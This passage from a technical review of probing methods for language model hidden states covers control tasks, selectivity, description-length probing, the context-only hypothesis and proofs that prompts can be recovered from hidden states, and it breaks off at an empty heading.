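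BERT's low score on gender is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a probe that could recognise each noun should learn its gender as easily as its number.

The experiment also has no untrained transformer for comparison, so GPT's near-perfect scores don't show that training taught it to carry number or gender forward. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports that probes for several linguistic features were considerably less accurate on a randomly initialised BERT than on the trained one, but those tasks were different and the result may not hold for five-word sentences. However, a fully random network would be unlikely to favour number over gender, since both would be arbitrary groupings of random word vectors. The gap between number and gender in BERT therefore probably reflects training.

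Klafka and Ettinger also did not test whether the models use what the probes decoded. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) tested this for grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a small language model, in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. When they removed the plural features from the subject in prompts such as "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. Removing singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default.

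Solinsky and Pakhomov found that altering some of the features that appeared on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. A probe could still predict grammatical number well from such features.

### Neighbouring words in BERT and ELMo

Klafka and Ettinger's templates show which properties of a word reach other positions. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how accurately hidden states preserve the surrounding words in ordinary English sentences from the web. Their probe, with one hidden layer of 64 units, predicted the word up to three places before or after the current one. It was trained on 43,124 examples and chose from 8,282 words. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over the left and right sides for the longer distances.

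| Hidden states | Word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two away | Three away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer for each task | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| ELMo, word vectors only | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

The last row is a better baseline than uniform chance, which is about 0.01%, because it shows how well a probe can guess the neighbours from the word alone. BERT's word vectors give similar figures, between 6% and 12%. BERT's best layer scores about 50 percentage points above this baseline for the next word, but only about 9 points above it for words three places away.

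These scores may understate how much useful context the hidden states hold. A probe that predicts "lawyers" instead of "lawyer" is counted as wrong, although its prediction would be almost as useful for many grammatical tasks.

### Recall as a rival explanation

Kunz and Kuhlmann's results undermine the assumption that a probe can't work out a sentence's grammar itself from the hidden states of only one or two words. Researchers often restrict probes to so few words for this reason. Suppose a probe is trained to predict whether "judge" is the object of "questioned". If the hidden states reveal the nearby words, the probe can learn from labelled sentences that a noun after a verb and "the" is usually the object. It would then be doing the parsing itself, using the hidden states only to identify the words.

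Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, which says that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone claiming to find linguistic structure in hidden states should be able to reject it. Rejecting it becomes harder the better a model preserves its input. High accuracy in naming earlier words supports the claim that hidden states encode earlier input, but it also means that high accuracy on grammar may come from the identity of those words alone.

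Zhang and Bowman answered a similar worry by noting that the networks with better tagging results recalled neighbouring words less well. That answer doesn't apply to BERT and ELMo, because BERT preserves neighbouring words more exactly than ELMo, and probes for syntax also tend to do better on BERT. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore ask whether BERT's advantage in syntax comes from preserving neighbouring words more exactly.

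They found none of the usual baselines sufficient to reject the hypothesis. Random word vectors and random labels mainly test how much a probe can memorise. An untrained network is the strongest of the four baselines because, unlike a model's own word vectors, it contains a record of neighbouring words. But a trained network might outperform it merely by keeping a clearer record of the same words.

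Limiting the probe's training data didn't resolve the question either. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name the grammatical link between two words and to detect whether one exists. If BERT's sixth layer held these links in a ready-made form, its advantage over BERT's word vectors should be greatest when labels are scarce. But the word vectors gave higher accuracy with up to 1,024 training examples for naming links and up to 512 for detecting them. The sixth layer was better only with more data. Scarce labels had favoured the trained network in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, but the network it was compared with had random word vectors.

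Even the length of the vectors affected the comparison. ELMo's word vectors have half as many numbers as its first layer. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the doubled vectors outperformed the first layer with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, the first layer scored 85.7% and the doubled vectors scored 72.9%.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that lower layers matter most for local tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, and higher layers for tasks that relate distant words. This is roughly the order of steps in a traditional language-processing system. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment, recall of immediate neighbours peaked in layers 2 and 3, and recall of more distant words in layers 5 and 6. Under the hypothesis, the order of the tasks might therefore reflect which words each layer preserves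 best.

### Testing the hypothesis with the words themselves

A more direct test is to give a predictor the neighbouring words and see whether hidden states still do better. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) had already made this comparison for ELMo, on tasks ranging from parts of speech to whether two phrases refer to the same person. One baseline used the word vectors of a word and one neighbour on each side. On average, it closed 72% of the performance gap between ELMo's word vectors and the full model. With two neighbours on each side, it closed 79%, and it matched ELMo at labelling phrases. Much of what ELMo adds on these tasks is available from a window of five words.

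The local explanation works less well over longer distances. When the task was to name the grammatical link between two words, the window baselines and a version of ELMo with random weights above its word vectors both got worse quickly as the words moved apart. The trained ELMo's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight others between them. ELMo already encodes individual words poorly from three places away, so exact recall is unlikely to explain why the drop was so small.

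In large language models, too, neighbouring words become harder to decode at some positions. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from the hidden states of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words split into several tokens, accuracy for the preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. It did not fall this way at other tokens, and at single-token names the probes identified the previous token nearly 100% of the time. If a linear probe could still decode a grammatical property where the neighbouring tokens are no longer linearly decodable, its success would be hard to explain with the context-only hypothesis.

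## Random labels for words, and how much a probe can memorise

A probe can score well by learning a separate answer for each word. If "lawyer" is always a noun in the training data, the probe only has to recognise the word to tag it correctly. To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same probe on labels unrelated to grammar, so that it could succeed only by memorising.

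### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has four steps.

1. List every distinct word (a word type) in the corpus and draw a random tag for each. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often, to match their frequency in the real data. "Run" might become a determiner and "lawyer" a past-tense verb.
2. Label the corpus accordingly. "Run" is now a determiner in both "the run" and "they run".
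3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A shuffled-label control gives different occurrences of the same word, such as "run", unrelated labels, so there is no pattern for a probe to learn. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, which a probe can learn by identifying the word and memorising its label. The probe's score is still limited, because it can do no better than chance on test words that were absent from its training data.

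Hewitt and Liang also built a control for grammatical dependencies, where the real task is finding the word that each word depends on. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", "lawyer" depends on "questioned". Since the answer is a position in the sentence, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, with text from the *Wall Street Journal*. For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by combining their hidden states through one matrix. An MLP probe has one or more hidden layers, here with 1,000 units each unless the table lists another size.

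| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
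| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the one-layer MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control. Its small advantage on real tags could therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe, which people often choose because they think it is too simple to learn a task by itself, gets the random tag right for 71% of words.

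The control measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no alternative. Real tags follow patterns, and a probe may learn those instead of memorising. So although the MLP's selectivity is 4.5, grammatical information in the hidden states may account for more than 4.5 of the MLP's 97.3 points.

The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often tagged singular proper nouns as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest that it had combined two cues, the plural ending and the fact that the word is a name. The linear probe made this error less often but was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

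### Simple or complex probes

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of limiting a probe. Shrinking it worked best for parts of speech. Cutting the MLP's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control. Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, which forces it to work through 10 intermediate numbers, had a similar but smaller effect. The two shrunken probes have about the same number of weights, yet the MLP still memorises far more random tags, so the number of weights doesn't determine how much a probe can memorise.

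Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but on dependencies it substantially lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved selectivity at some strengths. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time. It had little effect on the selectivity of most MLPs and slightly reduced that of some, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

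These results favour simple probes, but the two-layer MLP was still the most accurate on dependencies after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity. It scored 92.8%, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe and 90.5% for the one-layer MLP. Some information about sentence structure may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. Their approach tests whether information is there at all, whereas a simple probe tests whether it is easy to extract.

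More recent models show a similar pattern. Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed 25 transformers, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters, for each word's base form and its inflection (e.g. past tense or plural). MLP probes identified the base form slightly more accurately than linear probes but were less selective.

### How selectivity reverses a ranking of layers

Several studies had found that parts of speech are easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and added an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The table below shows the linear probe's results, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

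| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probes are more accurate because they can more easily recognise the word, which is a strong clue to its tag. This would also explain why accuracy on the untrained network is within a point of both trained layers.

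The reversal is weak evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better. It comes entirely from a 6-point drop in control-task accuracy from the first layer to the second. A layer can therefore become more selective just by losing information about which word it is processing. On the dependency task, the reversal appears only with the MLP. With the bilinear probe, the first layer is slightly ahead on selectivity as well as accuracy, with a selectivity of 6.7 against 6.2.

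### Measuring labels in bits

The conclusion may depend on the size of the probe and the amount of training data, so choosing these by hand is awkward. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, replaces accuracy with a measure of both how well the probe performs the task and how much effort it takes to learn it.

Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, 1 bit when $p$ is one half, and 5.49 bits when $p$ is 1/45. The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one.

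The online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both people then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the last label:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

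Here $x$ stands for the hidden states and $y$ for the labels, $t_1, \ldots, t_S$ mark the ends of the blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and most later steps doubled the total amount sent. A probe that needs many examples to learn the task uses many bits per label over more of the data, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

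The chance baseline is the uniform code, which gives each of the $K$ possible labels the same probability and uses $n \log_2 K$ bits to encode $n$ labels. The *Wall Street Journal* training data has 950,028 words and 45 tags, so the uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits, or 5,095 kilobits of 1,024 bits each. The table compares this with the online code for an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's, partly because they come from a different part of the corpus.

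| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real / control | Online code in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones when it reads the word vectors, so its selectivity there is negative. But the random tags take 75% more bits to encode, because the probe needs more examples to learn them. At the first layer, a real tag takes 0.10 bits on average and a random one takes 0.56, both far below the 5.49 bits of the uniform code. So a probe can produce a code much shorter than the uniform one just by memorising each word's tag.

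Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which adds the bits needed to encode the labels to the bits needed to specify the probe's weights at the required precision. The method removes units that add more bits than they save. Starting with 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers, it kept 55 and 35 for real tags at ELMo's first layer, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

Accuracy on the word vectors was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of ten probe designs, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The size of the gap in code length depends a good deal on the probe. At the first layer, the online code ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits for random tags, compared with 87 to 96 for real tags.

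ELMo's first layer has a shorter code for real tags than the second, as well as higher accuracy. The second layer looks better only if one subtracts the code length for the real task from that for the control, so description length doesn't settle the dispute over the layers in favour of selectivity.

### Trained and random networks in bits

The same measure can compare trained networks with random ones. For the random network, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and used random matrices above them. The table gives results for the first layer on four of their seven tasks.

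| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Uniform code | Word vectors | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 11,292 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 8,873 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Type of grammatical link | 94.0 / 90.3 | 1,118 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Same person or thing? | 92.9 / 90.7 | 203 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

The last four columns are in kilobits, and the last three of these give online code lengths. On parts of speech, the trained network is only 2.1 points more accurate than the random network, but the random network's code is 53% longer. Compared with the word vectors, the random network saves 168 kilobits on parts of speech and the trained network saves 270, so the random network still provides a large part of what context adds. For types of phrase, the savings are 68 and 579 kilobits, so random mixing of words hardly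 helps.

That last contrast depends on the code, however. With the variational code, the random network achieves about half of the trained network's saving on types of phrase, instead of 12%. Trained hidden states are better than random ones under both codes in all but one comparison across the seven tasks, but the size of the advantage differs between the codes.

Compression relative to the uniform code can also overstate how well a probe does, because that code ignores label frequencies, just as uniform chance does for accuracy. Voita and Titov mention an alternative code based on how often each label occurs. For the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person or thing, one answer is right about 78% of the time in a similar data set. If the proportion is the same here, a frequency-based code would need about 153 kilobits instead of 203, and the trained network's compression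 would be about threefold instead of fourfold.

### Does a random label isolate the probe?

To memorise a random label for each word, a probe must first recognise the word in the hidden state, so its accuracy on these labels depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang reasoned instead that hidden states can't encode random labels, so only the probe can learn them. Many researchers have adopted this reading, and Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as an indication that the hidden states encode the property.

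Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem with a different kind of probe. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that makes GPT-2 itself produce a symbol for the right tag, without a classifier on top of the hidden states. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a fully random one.

| Probe | Trained, real / control | Selectivity | Random, real / control |
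|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 / 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 / 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 / 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |
| Majority baseline | 12.6 / 6.6 | | 12.6 / 6.6 |

On the random network, the prefix barely beats the majority baseline, so Li and colleagues concluded that it learns little by itself. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, however, it is the least selective of the three probes. The prefix's control accuracy falls from 74.5% to 7.7% when the network is random, and the other two probes' control accuracy also falls. Control accuracy therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the probe, which should otherwise learn random tags from any network.

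This is good evidence against treating control accuracy as a property of the probe, but weaker evidence that the prefix is a good probe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix has trained parameters and could learn the task. The prefix also works by steering GPT-2's own computation, and they suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent this. A low score on a random network may therefore mean only that the prefix needs a working model.

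### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, which keep the real labels and randomise the hidden states instead. They measured both by cross-entropy, the average cost of a label in the sense used above. For labels $T$ and hidden states $R$, a probe's cross-entropy is

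$$\mathrm{CE} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

$H(T)$ is the lowest cross-entropy achievable from the label frequencies alone, $I(T;R)$ is the most that the hidden states can reduce it, and KL is the amount added because the probe falls short of the best possible predictor. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has learned the task well, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

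Writing $C$ for the random labels and $\mathrm{KL}_C$ for the probe's shortfall on them, the difference between the control and the real task is

$$\mathrm{CE}_C - \mathrm{CE} = H(C) - H(T) + I(T;R) - I(C;R) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}.$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the hidden states, which makes $I(C;R)$ zero. The difference then equals the information about the real labels, plus a constant and the gap between the two shortfalls. Control functions have the same kind of error, so the two criteria should favour the same probes.

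The assumption doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Their random label depends on the word, and an MLP that predicts it with 92.8% accuracy shows that the label and the hidden state are far from independent. In the extreme case where the hidden state fully identifies the word, $I(C;R)$ equals $H(C)$, and the difference becomes

$$\mathrm{CE}_C - \mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL} - H(T \mid R),$$

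where $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the real label that remains when the hidden state is known. Only $\mathrm{KL}_C$ can make this positive. A positive result then means that the probe had trouble memorising random labels, and says little about how much grammatical information the hidden states hold.

The experiments also don't show that the two criteria are equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings on a multilingual BERT by both criteria, in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based versions of the same criterion. But those correlations were also only 0.06 to 0.18, so someone using one criterion could easily choose a different probe from someone using the other.

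### When the label belongs to the word

If hidden states identify words well, selectivity can be negative because a probe can easily learn a random label for each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probed two Pythia language models at 19 points during training. Two of its tasks were to predict how far a word is from the word it depends on, and how deep it is in the sentence's grammatical tree. Selectivity was negative throughout, because both properties vary with context and are harder to decode than a random label attached to the word. But it rose steadily during training, so these properties were probably becoming easier to decode.

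The opposite problem arises when the word almost determines the label. Li and Subramani found that linear probes identified a word's base form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, but with selectivity close to zero. For inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. They attribute the high accuracy on base forms mostly to surface correlations, but selectivity would be low even if the hidden states preserved every word perfectly, because the real task and the control are almost the same. "Walked" has the base form "walk" in nearly every sentence, just as it has the same random label in every sentence.

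Control tasks can't test whether a hidden state encodes exactly which word appeared earlier. Suppose a probe has to name which of thirty animals appeared five tokens ago. Giving each animal its own random label only renames the classes, so the probe should do equally well on both tasks and selectivity would be about zero.

Random labels are more useful when the probed property belongs to an earlier word. Klafka and Ettinger's probes, for example, may have memorised the gender of each of the 100 nouns. A control could randomly assign each noun one of two labels and train the same probe to predict these labels from the hidden state at the verb. High accuracy would show that the probe could have memorised the nouns' genders.

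### When words don't repeat

A control task can't measure memorisation if no test word occurs in the training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study of character counts, omits the control for this reason. Its probe could still exploit a cue such as word frequency, since long words tend to be rare.

Some of Wang and colleagues' probes predicted how common words and word sequences are, with no overlap between training and test sequences. The control probes had a negative $R^2$, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probes' $R^2$. In some cases, selectivity exceeded 1, the maximum possible $R^2$.

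Some researchers use the term "control task" more loosely. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses it for giving each test question a random answer from A to D. If the probe is tested on questions it wasn't trained on, it can't predict these answers better than chance, however large it is, so the method amounts to a shuffled-label control.

Control tasks also don't fit labels that belong to whole sentences. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used a control task for parts of speech in six languages, and selectivity was consistently positive in all but Igbo. For news topics they used an untrained network as the baseline, because a topic has no single word to attach a random label to. They also used random networks for names of people and places, which can span several words.

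Even so, a control can show that a measure of success is misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed function vectors, which are taken from a model's activations and induce it to perform a task. The study counted a probe as right if the correct answer was among its top ten guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, MLP probes scored at least 82% for all six models, but control probes did as well or better. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could get most answers right by always listing the same ones.

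### Shortcuts in context and position

A word-level control doesn't account for the words around the target. Suppose a probe tags "run" as a noun because it detects from the hidden state that the previous word was "the". On the control task, "run" has the same random label after "the" as after "they", so detecting the previous word doesn't help. The shortcut raises the score only on the real task, which increases selectivity. High selectivity is therefore compatible with Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis that probes use only the identity of the neighbouring words. A short description length is also compatible with it, since a probe can learn some patterns of neighbouring words from few examples.

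If a label is more common near the start of a text, a probe can also use any trace of position in the hidden state to predict it. The random labels have no connection with position, so this shortcut raises the probe's accuracy only on the real labels.

To test for a particular shortcut, a researcher can attach the random labels to the feature it relies on instead of to the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with positions. The control shows only how easily a probe could memorise one answer per position, not how well those answers would match the real labels, which an input-only baseline measures directly.

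Wang and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement with a probe that predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. They attached random labels to the last word before the verb, and built a look-up table that predicts the verb's number from that word. The table was right 84.7% of the time, against 66.9% for the majority baseline. The test sentences all had a noun between subject and verb that differed from the subject in number. Such a noun often comes right before the verb, which probably explains why the last word was so informative. A probe with 80% accuracy would have beaten the majority baseline by 13 points but done worse than a table that doesn't use the subject.

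## Recovering the whole prompt from hidden states

The probes described so far read one property or one word at a time, but a hidden state might identify the entire text before it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in almost every transformer with a causal mask, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token. That hidden state then contains everything about the earlier input, so we learn very little from the claim that it contains some particular property.

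### The theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The function here takes a prompt and returns the final-layer hidden state at its last token. The theorem requires four conditions.

- The model has a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Every component is real-analytic, which is a strict form of smoothness. Softmax, layer normalisation and the common GELU activation qualify. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
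- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a last-token state is zero. Because of the causal mask, the result also holds at earlier positions, so the state at the fifth token identifies the first five tokens.

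The proof starts with two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

The prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ might turn one prompt into the number $w^2$ and the other into $3w$. These prompts collide only at $w = 0$ and $w = 3$, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 3.

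Nikolaou and colleagues can rule out the case where $h$ is zero everywhere by finding a single choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, they choose weights that reduce the last state to its token and position vectors. If the difference comes earlier, they make one attention head put almost all its attention on the first token that differs. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any of them collide is also zero. They also show that a step of gradient descent can't map a region of possible weights with volume to one without volume, so training almost never leads to a collision.

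The theorem holds before training as well as after it, so the hidden states of an untrained transformer identify the prompt just as fully.

Two different prompts can produce the same hidden state if someone designs the model that way, for example by giving two words the same vector. The proof also doesn't quite match how developers train large models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to popular optimisers such as Adam, but it excludes gradient clipping and low-precision arithmetic, which are both common.

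### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. No two states were within $10^{-6}$ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave 343 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B. They again found no collisions.

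GPT-2 has about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, so no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The tests show that collisions are at least very rare among ordinary texts.

The threshold of $10^{-6}$ is also very small compared with ordinary rounding differences. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama in two 16-bit number formats. Changing the format moved the hidden states by an average of 0.002 at the first layer and 0.93 at the last. These shifts are about as large as the smallest gaps between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but someone who ran a model in the wrong format might be unable to distinguish the closest prompts.

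### How much fits into 768 numbers

The proof treats hidden states as real numbers, whose unlimited digits can hold unlimited information, but the numbers in a computer can hold only a limited amount. Each hidden state of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates. The model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so specifying one token takes $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One hidden state, at 16 bits per coordinate | 12,288 |
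| 20 arbitrary tokens | 312 |
| 1,024 arbitrary tokens, the longest prompt GPT-2 accepts | about 16,000 |

A single state with 16-bit coordinates has almost forty times the bits needed to encode a 20-token prompt. But there are more possible 1,024-token prompts than possible states, so some of them must share a state whatever the weights are. The longest prompts that could all have distinct states are 786 tokens long. With 32-bit coordinates, the state would have 24,576 bits, and collisions at 1,024 tokens would no longer be inevitable.

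This is consistent with the theorem, which is about real numbers. It may also matter little for ordinary text, because most of those token sequences are gibberish. Text that people write is predictable and takes far fewer bits per token to encode, so all the 1,024-token prompts that anyone ever uses could still have different states.

Capacity is only an upper limit, however, and different prompts can share a hidden state even when there are far fewer prompts than possible states. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits per coordinate, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. At 8 bits, none did. The prompts came from a pool of 100,000 texts, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and a state of this model has 16,384 bits even at 4 bits per coordinate. The rounding was crude because the largest value in each layer set the scale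 for every coordinate, so a few extreme values could have left the grid too coarse for the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, not the hidden states.

Repetitive prompts can be hard to recover even at normal precision. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the effect of position fades with distance, two prompts that differ only in whether the last token is repeated once more have final states that get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. In Gemma 7B, the difference between a string of ones and the same string with an extra one was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Rounding may therefore erase the exact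 number of ones, even though the hidden state encodes it in theory.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained input vectors so that a frozen language model could reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens from just one of them. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that how much text a vector can hold also depends on the frozen model that reconstructs it. But when a model reads a text normally, its hidden states are not optimised in this way to store the text word for word.

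### Recovery from the states at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer.

1. The first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state.
2. With the first token known, it tries candidates for the second token until one reproduces the second state.
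3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

Trying every candidate would take up to 50,257 runs per token in GPT-2, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which to try first. In tests on two larger models, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a different search on GPT-2 small that also uses the whole matrix of last-layer states, one vector per position. At each position, the method starts with an arbitrary input vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's output resembles the target state. It then tests the real tokens whose vectors are nearest to the adjusted one. The table shows both groups' results for GPT-2 small. Each group used a single graphics processor, but the two processors were of different types.

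| Method | Tested by | Prompts | Recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | Nikolaou and colleagues | 100 of 20 tokens | 100% | 1.4 |
| Candidates in random order | Nikolaou and colleagues | 100 of 20 tokens | 100% | 194 |
| SIPIT | Słowikowski and Majewski | 100 of 10 tokens | 100% | 0.65 |
| Gradient search, up to 2,000 candidates | Słowikowski and Majewski | 450 of 10 tokens | 66.9% | 15.4 |
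| Gradient search, up to 10,000 candidates | Słowikowski and Majewski | 200 of 10 tokens | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The most accurate version of the gradient search takes about four and a half minutes for ten tokens. It can also test a fifth of the vocabulary at each position, so some of its accuracy comes from trial and error. Most of its mistakes were on very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose word vectors lie close together. Names and digits were much easier to recover.

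The mistakes come from the search, not from ambiguity in the hidden states. When the method chose a wrong token, the states it produced no longer matched the targets, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. An attacker could therefore tell, without seeing the original text, whether a recovery had worked.

These results matter for privacy, because anyone who stores or transmits a full set of hidden states is in effect handling the text. But they provide little evidence about whether later states encode earlier words, because both methods identify each token from the state at its own position. Switching off attention in every layer would remove all information about earlier tokens from each state, but SIPIT would still work because each state would still identify its own token.

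### Recovery from a single state

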